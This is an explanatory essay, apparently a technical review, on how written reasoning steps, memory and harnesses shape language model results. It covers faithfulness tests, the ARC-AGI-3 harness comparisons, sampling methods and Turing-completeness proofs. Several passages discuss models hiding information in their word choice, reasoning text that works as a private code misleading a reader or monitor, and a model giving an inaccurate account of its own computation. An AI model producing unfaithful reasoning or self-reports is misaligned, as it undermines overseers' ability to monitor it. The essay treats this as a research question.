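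In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the original model used the false number to calculate 6% and chose 4.67% as the closest option.

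The table shows how often the model gave a different answer, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the text.

| Test | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
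| ARC, easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the easy science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer with or without the written steps. In algebra, the steps mattered a great deal. On LogiQA, they often changed the answer but barely improved the score, so a model can depend on its steps without gaining much accuracy from them. On HellaSwag, the steps lowered the score.

Lanham and colleagues tested two other ways the text might help. When another model paraphrased the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, so the model probably wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. When they replaced the reasoning with filler tokens (dots), accuracy didn't rise, although a later model, GPT-6 Astra, does gain from filler tokens.

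Larger models depended less on their steps in most of the tests, as one would expect if they could work out more of the answer in a single pass. How a model produces its steps also affects how much it depends on them. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models split a question into smaller ones and answered those. Corrupting this kind of reasoning changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought.

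Counting changed answers misses cases where the model becomes less sure but gives the same answer. *LIFT* (2025) therefore uses a version of the cutting test that measures probability. For step i in the reasoning r = (r₁, …, rₙ), the score is

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where q is the question and a is the answer. If removing step i and everything after it lowers the answer's probability from 90% to 30%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score near zero means that the earlier steps had already settled the answer.

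### Training on traces from the wrong maze

These tests change the steps after training. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, instead trained models on steps unrelated to the problem. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search program called A* solved each maze and recorded every square it considered. The researchers trained small transformers, with about 380 million weights, to write this record, called a trace, and then the path. For comparison, they also trained models on shuffled traces, so that each maze came with the trace of a different maze.

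The table gives the percentage of correct paths in mazes of the kind used in training and in cave-like mazes, a kind new to all the models. The last column shows how many of the correct paths in mazes of the familiar kind came with a valid trace.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Familiar mazes | Caves | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
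| No loops | Shuffled | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Shuffled | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

The models trained on shuffled traces wrote out a search of an unrelated maze, yet they usually gave the right path more often than the models trained on correct traces. Reinforcement learning increased the mismatch between correct answers and valid traces. For the model trained on correct traces and mazes with random walls, it raised the score from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

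A shuffled trace contains no facts about the maze, so it can't help by storing them. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than meaning. When they shuffled only some of the traces, performance at first got worse but recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. The trace may also work like filler tokens. Mazes may suit that kind of help, since a network can find paths in parallel with fairly few layers. The answer is itself a long list of moves, so even a model with a useless trace writes down part of its solution and reads it back.

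For arithmetic, the content seems to matter more. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything from the written steps except numbers and symbols, and this made little difference, so the models needed the intermediate results but not the sentences around them. The results didn't have to be readable either. On five-digit multiplication, special tokens that each stood for a whole number worked better than ordinary digits, though they did worse on another task with larger numbers.

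Valmeekam and colleagues accordingly argue only that the steps don't need to have a meaning people can read, not that they never have one.

### A record that drives the answer without explaining it

Levy and colleagues argue that written steps are state, meaning whatever a process has to store in order to continue. A log describes what has already happened, but state only has to be useful for what comes next. Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all the earlier ones:

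Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

For 42, this gives 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. The program needs the numbers it has already written, but nobody would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of 42. A different program could write down only every other number and recalculate the missing ones each time it uses them. Another could add ten to every number it writes, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract the ten before using them. That program would still work correctly, but a reader who assumed the written numbers were the ones used in the calculation would be wrong.

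*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) goes further and objects to calling such text "thinking" at all. Valmeekam and colleagues likewise think it is unwise to rely on written reasoning to monitor a model for safety, and would rather have someone else check its answers.

But written steps can be an important cause of the answer without describing the whole computation. The changed percentage in the television question led to the wrong answer in exactly the way a reader would expect. Altering the text can even reveal part of the computation that the text leaves out. Another formula for the Catalan numbers uses only the previous number, multiplying 14 by 3 to get 42. Both formulas produce the same sequence, so a reader can't tell from the sequence which one the model used. But if someone changes the 14 to 15, the sum gives 44 and the multiplication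 gives 45.

How often real models use a private code is an open question. Levy and colleagues point out that training on so much ordinary text may encourage a model to use words in roughly their usual sense, since an elaborate code would go against most of what it has learned. They also note that a model must use the same text to continue a calculation and to describe it to someone else, and the most efficient notes for continuing may not be the clearest description. Claude's wrong account of how it had added two numbers shows that a fluent description can mislead, but Claude gave that account after the answer, so it couldn't have served as working memory.

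### Errors that stay in the text

In the written version of the cups problem, one wrong letter spoils every row after it. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. Sinha and colleagues turn this round to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a half:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69, and at 99.9% it is about 693. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore make tasks ten times as long feasible.

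The formula assumes that p stays the same, but in their experiments it fell as the text grew. They used the dictionary task again, giving the models one word per turn and asking for the running total without written reasoning. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within the first 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also declined. Earlier errors don't fully explain this decline, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

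To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with prepared ones, some correct and some wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models did worse than on the first turn even with an error-free history, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Adding errors lowered accuracy further. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after a correct history but also got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. It likely happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them.

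Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps didn't remove the effect, and asking it to check its answers helped only partly. Reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to favor correct answers over consistency with the earlier text. Another possible reason is that the software removed their reasoning from previous turns, which left less text to match. They didn't refer to their earlier totals in what they wrote, so they presumably added up the numbers again from the words.

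The task is artificial and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but Sinha and colleagues report the same effect in tests where agents shop online, do household tasks in a simulated home or answer research questions. Removing old turns from the text reduced the effect in ordinary models as well. A model can't remove old turns by writing, since writing only adds to the text. It can write a correction, but the mistake stays in its context until the harness deletes it, and the harness may also delete results that the model still needs.

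## Keeping or deleting earlier reasoning: the ARC-AGI-3 tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and ARC Prize ran models through a set of puzzle games with two harnesses. One harness deleted the model's hidden reasoning after every move, and the other kept it. The weights stayed the same, so the experiment tested the effect of removing a model's earlier reasoning without changing the model itself.

### Games without instructions

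ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. No instructions explain what the keys do or how to win. In one game, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to work out that the goal is to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

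*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report on the benchmark, scores each level by the number of actions the player needs:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the player's number of actions and h is a human baseline, roughly the median among the testers who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and the test ends if it takes five times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6, so a model that finishes only the first level gets at most 1/21 of the points, or about 5%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

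Only moves in the game count as actions. A model loses no points for reasoning between moves, however much it does, and the prompt doesn't explain the scoring. Because of the squaring, a model can triple its score without finishing three times as many levels. If it finishes the same levels in half as many actions, its score on them can rise fourfold.

### What each harness keeps

The model gives one action per reply, so a game of 100 moves takes 100 replies. Before each reply, a reasoning model writes reasoning that the user doesn't see. The Standard harness keeps the visible reply, including any notes the model put there, and drops the reasoning.

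ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example of such a note: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". It lists three changes to a puzzle's moving parts, in order. A model that makes this plan in its hidden reasoning but doesn't copy it into the reply has to work it out again after the first move.

The harness that OpenAI examined also used rolling truncation, discarding the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 grids. A model that learned on the fifth move what a key does, and made no note of it, would have lost the evidence by the fiftieth move.

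The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations. With OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning in the conversation from one request to the next and uses compaction to replace a long history with a shorter version. According to OpenAI's launch page for the model Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, each round of compaction may also leave out details, such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's coding tool Codex therefore has an experimental option that lets Astra keep notes and search its old context windows.

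The prompt is also part of the harness. ARC Prize's original prompt included a statement that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. In mid-2026, ARC Prize reworded the prompt to invite the model more openly to carry information forward. It didn't retest the six earlier models because this would have cost about $40,000, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Their scores, all close to zero, are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones.

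### Players who start again every turn

Before anyone at OpenAI questioned the harness, ARC Prize had looked for the causes of these low scores in the models. Its staff reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%.

In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect but kept reopening the question of what kind of game it was playing, moving between Tetris, Frogger, Pong and others. ARC Prize concluded that the model had difficulty compressing its observations into a theory. But a player who loses its reasoning after every move would probably behave in much the same way. (These descriptions come from a special mode that got GPT-5.5 to explain itself more, so its official run may have looked different.)

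Opus 4.7 had a different problem in another game. It finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That mistake didn't stop it from finishing the first level, but it did on the second, where the model kept a version of the same theory and never recovered. Keeping more of its reasoning might not have helped, since it failed because of an idea it had already kept.

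### Two settings and GPT-5.6 Sol

After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, two OpenAI employees, Bigio and Sanders, examined its attempts and found that it was interpreting the game from scratch on every turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the hidden reasoning and replacing rolling truncation with compaction raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs of human play that the average tester would have scored 48%.

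The model did much better while writing far less than it had in the original harness, so the extra computation from longer writing can't explain the gain. In the original harness, it seems to have used most of its tokens redoing reasoning it had already done.

Deleting old reasoning doesn't always do this much damage. The reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' dictionary task coped with it because the words they had to add up were still in the text. In a game, the model has to use moves to gather evidence, and rolling truncation eventually removes that evidence along with the conclusions.

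OpenAI changed both settings and published no score for either one alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It reports that keeping the reasoning shortened the model's thinking before each move and made its strategies more coherent, and that compaction then raised the score further. OpenAI ran the test itself and had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of the next model support its result.

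### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games, which it keeps for testing commercial models. It used both harnesses and six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much hidden reasoning the model does. The table gives costs rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
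| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The score depends heavily on reasoning effort with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Even at the lowest effort setting, the adapter scores 34 points higher than the Standard harness does at the highest. The adapter's scores are so close to 100% that they would hide any moderate benefit from more reasoning, so effort might matter more on harder games.

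With the setting "none" in the bottom row, Astra does no hidden reasoning before a reply, but it still plays for many turns, sees the result of every move, and can write notes in its replies to read later. The row therefore doesn't measure what Astra can do in one forward pass. In the tests of answering at once, Astra had to give the answer to the Einstein question as its first token, so it couldn't try something and look at the result first.

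In the bottom row, the adapter raised the score by 61.5 points, even though there should be no hidden reasoning to keep if Astra writes none at this setting. Most of that gain presumably comes from how the adapter handles the visible history, including compaction, but ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately.

Another odd result is that Astra did worse with low effort than with none in the Standard harness. One guess is that with low effort, the model works through the problem in its hidden reasoning, which the harness deletes, whereas with none it has to work in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. The adapter keeps both, and with it Astra did no worse with low effort than with none. Chance may also have played a part, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once.

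The adapter runs also cost less at every setting. Across the public and semi-private games, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses, and on these the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Over all the runs, they took a little more than a quarter as long. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

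### Different weights in the same harness

Comparing Sol with Astra shows how much depends on the model. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists Astra's official scores on the public games, and the table below compares them with the figures that OpenAI and ARC Prize published. "Richer" means a harness that keeps hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Games | Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
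|---|---|---|---|
| 25 public | Standard | 13.3% | 68.3% |
| 25 public | Richer | 38.3% | 100.0% |
| 55 semi-private | Standard | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| 55 semi-private | Richer | – | 99.9% |

On the public games, changing the harness added 25 points for Sol and about 32 for Astra. Changing the model added 55 points in the Standard harness and about 62 in the richer one. Astra without its earlier reasoning also did much better than Sol with its own. The new model therefore accounts for more of the improvement than the new harness, at least for this pair. The split isn't exact, because Astra reached the top of the scale and might otherwise have gained more from the harness. The comparison also doesn't show what made Astra better, since it may differ from Sol in architecture as well as training.

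OpenAI's launch page mixes the two kinds of change. It compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra ran in the richer harness, according to a footnote. Sol scored 38.3% in such a harness, but on the public games, so that score can't replace the 7.8%. A fair comparison is either Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, or Astra's 100% with Sol's 38.3%. The summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* also gives one score per model without naming the harness, so it's unclear whether Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% should be compared with Astra's 62.7% or its 99.9%.

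The technical report describes the public games as intentionally easier than the semi-private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. Scores in the Standard harness support the technical report's description. Sol and Astra both scored about 5 points higher on the public games, and Claude Opus 5 scored 40.7% on them compared with 30.2% on the semi-private set.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that Sol came out after the public games were online, so its training data may have included material about them. This might inflate Sol's score in either harness, but it doesn't easily explain why the same model did so much better when it could keep its reasoning.

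ARC Prize mentions only retained reasoning and compaction in its description of Astra's adapter, and its policy is to leave code tools off unless it states otherwise. Pan and colleagues nevertheless list the adapter run among the systems that execute code. If they were right, the adapter would have added computation as well as memory.

### Which test is fair

ARC Prize wants to compare models under identical, minimal conditions. The Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game and lets it choose what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to work under these conditions. A shared interface also stops a developer from improving its score with software that only its own model can use.

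The technical report gives an example of what ARC Prize wanted to avoid. Researchers built a harness after studying three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on games the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the skill in the first game evidently came from the people who wrote the harness.

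This example doesn't count against retained reasoning, though, because keeping a model's own text adds no knowledge of the games. OpenAI argues that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning in the conversation, and that ChatGPT and Codex use them that way. A harness that deletes the reasoning puts the model in a situation it rarely meets in training or in use. On this view, the model scores low partly because it needs its earlier results and partly because it hasn't learned to manage without them. The tests can't separate these causes. A model trained to copy every important result into its visible notes might lose much less in the Standard harness.

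The comparison with people partly supports OpenAI's side. A human tester remembers on the tenth move what they were thinking on the ninth, without having to choose which thoughts to keep. ARC Prize could reply that people do this with their own memory, whereas the model relies on software to save its text. But the Standard harness also saves text for the model, so the two sides disagree about how much to save.

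François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if the testers report settings and costs. ARC Prize has since decided to publish scores from both harnesses.

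TNW's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, draws a stronger conclusion by crediting the software with the 99.9%. The article adds that an assembled system earned this score, while the product on sale is a model. That second point is reasonable, although any developer can switch on the same features. The headline goes too far, because a similar harness took Sol only to 38.3% on the public games, and TNW itself calls the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in the Standard harness enormous.

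The adapter is closer to the paper in the multiplication example than to the calculator. Astra depended on it for its last 37 points, but the adapter contained no rules of the games and chose no moves. It preserved plans and theories that came from forward passes of the same weights.

### Harnesses that also run programs

Other harnesses have produced equally high scores by adding much more than memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the makers of a software kit for agents, claims a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5 and compares it with the model's official 30.16%, which comes from the semi-private games. The right comparison is almost certainly with Opus 5's 40.7% on the public games, because the post mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, and, as *Schema* (2026) explains, ARC Prize doesn't release the other sets for general use. The near-perfect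 score is also the vendor's own claim, and ARC Prize doesn't normally verify such scores.

Even with the right baseline, the gain is weak evidence about the effect of retained reasoning. The Strands harness stored a complete log of each game that the model could search, and it let the model write and run programs. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. A script that tries thousands of moves in a simulated copy of a game does work that the model would otherwise have to do in its forward passes or not do at all.

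Results for Sol give a rough idea of how much such additions can matter. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness with a separate memory system, in which the model writes a program to predict the effect of each move, checks the predictions against the game and then uses the program to search for a solution. Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this harness, compared with 38.3% when OpenAI only kept its reasoning and compacted its history. The two tests differed in other ways, including a two-hour limit in NVIDIA's, so the 47-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the programs and the extra memory.

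## Programs that sample, search and store for the model

Software can help a model by running scripts, as the Strands harness did for Opus 5. It can also run the model many times on one question, choose among the answers and store results exactly. How much credit the model deserves depends on which of these jobs the software does.

### Twenty tries at one problem

Suppose a model solves a certain problem 10% of the time, and a program runs it 20 times with fresh random draws. All 20 attempts fail with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one right answer is

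1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Sampling 20 different answers from a model doesn't change its weights, and someone still has to find the right answer. If the answers are computer programs, software can run tests on them. If they are numbers, software can choose the most common one, which works when the wrong answers are scattered. But if the model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, a vote over many attempts will nearly always choose a wrong answer, so a single attempt is more likely to be right.

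The 88% also applies only to a single problem. A model that scores 10% on a whole test might solve the same tenth of the problems every time, in which case extra attempts add nothing.

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It leaves out the difficulty of choosing the correct attempt, so it measures what the model can produce rather than what a user would get.

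### Skills already in the weights

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities. In this kind of training, a program rewards the model for correct final answers. For mathematics, they compared the trained models with their base models, which had learned only to predict text.

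The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% for single attempts, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Training apparently made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but less likely to solve some that it had solved very rarely.

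Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the GSM8K problems it solved less than 5% of the time. Of the 25 such problems it had solved, 24 had at least one solution that was sound throughout. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Other kinds of training can add abilities. A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its own base model no matter how many attempts both were given.

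Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get similar improvements from base models without further training, by changing only how software samples the text. Software normally picks one token at a time, which can favour a token with many mediocre continuations. If one complete text beginning with A has a probability of 40%, and three beginning with B have 20% each, B is the more probable opening, but the most probable complete text begins with A.

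Low-temperature sampling, a common way to favour probable text, raises the probability of each token to a power α and rescales. For example, if the first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6, then with α = 2 they get weights of 0.4² and 0.6², so B is chosen 69% of the time. Karan and Du instead raise the probability of the complete text to the power α. If A has only one possible continuation and B has three equally likely ones, A then gets 0.4², or 0.16, while B gets 3 × 0.2², or 0.12, so A is chosen 57% of the time.

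Nobody can list every possible text, so their program approximates this:

1. The model writes the next 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability min(1, p(x′)^α q(x | x′) / p(x)^α q(x′ | x)).
4. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next 192 tokens.

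Here p is the probability that the model gives a text, and q is the probability that a rewrite turns one version into the other. These are the results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α = 4:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

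Most of the improvement on MATH500 came from low-temperature sampling, so the score from ordinary sampling is a weak baseline. Power sampling added another 5.8 points and used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Its largest lead over reinforcement learning was 59.8 points, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, but part of that lead came from training on mathematics, which had lowered the model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

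The program searches through alternative versions, but it only compares probabilities that the model supplies. It contains no mathematical knowledge and has no access to correct answers, so the skill must come from the model's weights.

It is doubtful that this works on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base with problems from the AIME mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, the model scored 13.75% with power sampling and 13.33% when it took the most probable token each time. On 90 earlier problems, it scored 10.00% with power sampling and 11.11% with the most probable tokens. Across these problems, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% with ordinary sampling to 22.4% with power sampling.

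*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. It argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if training follows a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether training on a larger scale would change their result.

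The meaning of "already in the weights" is also open to question. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Their base models needed at most about a thousand, which is a real ability but not a very useful one without something to pick out the correct solution. Raising the success rate from one in a thousand to one in two makes a large practical difference, even if the model could already write every solution.

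### A fixed model with unlimited memory

A language model that reads a limited amount of text and always picks the most probable token can receive only a finite number of different inputs. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that this makes it a finite automaton, which cannot run every algorithm. He connected Flan-U-PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, to an outside memory and proved that the combination can carry out any computation that a computer can.

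The proof uses a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with the right symbols. This one has only 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, it moves right whatever it reads, but a 0 sends it to state B and a 1 keeps it in A. The outside memory holds the tape, the position of the head and a prompt for each state. Each step of the machine goes as follows:

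1. A simple program fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol under the head.
2. The model reads the prompt, which contains the rule, and writes down the new symbol, the direction of movement and the next state.
3. The program copies these into the memory.

One state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29 cases instead of 30. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29, and it gave the right output each time. Any longer computation repeats these cases, so these checks complete the proof.

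The model contributes little of this power. In each step it evaluates a single "if" statement that is already in the prompt. Schuurmans couldn't get it to handle "if-then-else" reliably and had to rewrite the rules. A table with 29 entries could replace the model. Without the memory, which can grow without limit, the system would again be a finite automaton.

A later proof needs no separate memory. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro read two symbols near the front of a long string. The software added the model's output to the end of the string and moved the reading position forward by one symbol, so the string worked like a loop of tape. The prompt contained 2,027 rules, and the researchers checked that the model applied every one correctly. The result is stronger in one respect than the theorems about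 written reasoning, because it applies to a model Google had already released, while those theorems show only that suitable weights exist.

But the string serves as the memory, and software has to store it however long it gets. The software also feeds the model from the front of the string, whereas in ordinary generation the model continues from the most recent text. The method is also extremely slow. When the Turing machine moves right and needs more tape, that one step takes n(n − 1)² + 4n runs of the model for a string of n symbols. For 100 symbols, that is 980,500 runs.

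The paper also shows that the system is universal only if the model can add more than one symbol at a time. Otherwise the string in use never grows, because each step also leaves one symbol behind. A 4-gram model, which is little more than a table of short word sequences, can do the same job as the language model, so universality is no evidence that a model reasons well. Schuurmans and colleagues think the practical advantage of a language model is that it lets people describe what they want in ordinary language.

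### Text stored outside the context window

Outside storage can help with ordinary tasks as well. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the user's text as a variable in a Python program instead of putting it all in the context window. At first, the model receives only a short description, including the length of the text and its opening words. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and runs a language model on each piece. The results go into other variables. (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the name for a related design, which solves each subproblem in a fresh context and passes back only the answer.)

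In one test, OOLONG-Pairs, the model must find all the pairs of entries in a list that meet some condition. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs. The model can label the entries one at a time, and a loop can then check every pair. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5. In the last column, GPT-5-mini handles the pieces.

| Test | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With code | With code and model calls |
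|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Questions about software | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |

The BrowseComp-Plus texts were too long for GPT-5, which can read 272,000 tokens at once. The OOLONG-Pairs texts fit easily, but GPT-5 still failed almost completely without code. On OOLONG, which requires judging the meaning of nearly every line, code alone made the result worse. Zhang and colleagues saw why in runs of another model, Qwen3-Coder, whose code could only search for keywords when it couldn't call a language model.

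Much of the benefit comes from storing the text outside the model's context window, and other harnesses can do that too. The coding agent OpenCode scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus when it kept the text in a file.

Zhang and colleagues also tested LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on each other. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone, 50.6% with the recursive program, and 65.6% when the prompt also contained hints on how to divide up the problems. On the mathematics problems, the program lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and adding the hints raised it to 32.0%. People therefore supplied part of the plan that the model carried out, which matters when judging how much the model contributed.

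### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and moves the n − 1 on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then

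T(n) = 2 T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 7 moves with three disks, 1,023 with ten, and 1,048,575 with twenty. The plan is short, but each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed to carry it out.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple asked reasoning models to write out every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models solved small versions but began to fail at seven or eight disks, and the researchers took this as a sign of a limit on the models' reasoning.

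One objection was that long solutions don't fit in a model's answer. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, so even at five tokens per move the answer would need more than 160,000 tokens. The Apple researchers replied that the models failed long before they ran out of room. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. The researchers also removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from the experiment.

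Their reply deals with the length limit, but an early mistake doesn't show that a model lacks the plan. If, on a rough reading of their figure, half of all attempts contain a mistake by move 40, Sinha and colleagues' formula for a constant error rate implies that the model makes the right move about 98.3% of the time but gets through all 255 moves in only about 1.2% of attempts.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the models wrote much less once the puzzles became too hard for them, which accumulated slips don't explain. It also reports that some starting positions in the Apple study had no solution. This is a serious flaw, but it doesn't affect the standard Hanoi puzzle, which can always be solved.

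*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised a different objection, that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each Hanoi move is a trivial decision, while some puzzles with short solutions require a lot of search. It also reports a preliminary test in which several of the same models were asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens.

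The test is good evidence that the models had the plan in some form and could state it. They may have recalled it without working anything out, though, because the recursive program is a standard textbook example. The computer running the program tracks the disks and makes every move, so the test is no evidence that the models could follow the plan for 32,767 moves.

### A million single moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved a puzzle with more than a million moves without a mistake, with a model making every move itself. For each move, a program starts a new run of the model on the current position. The model writes the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next run.

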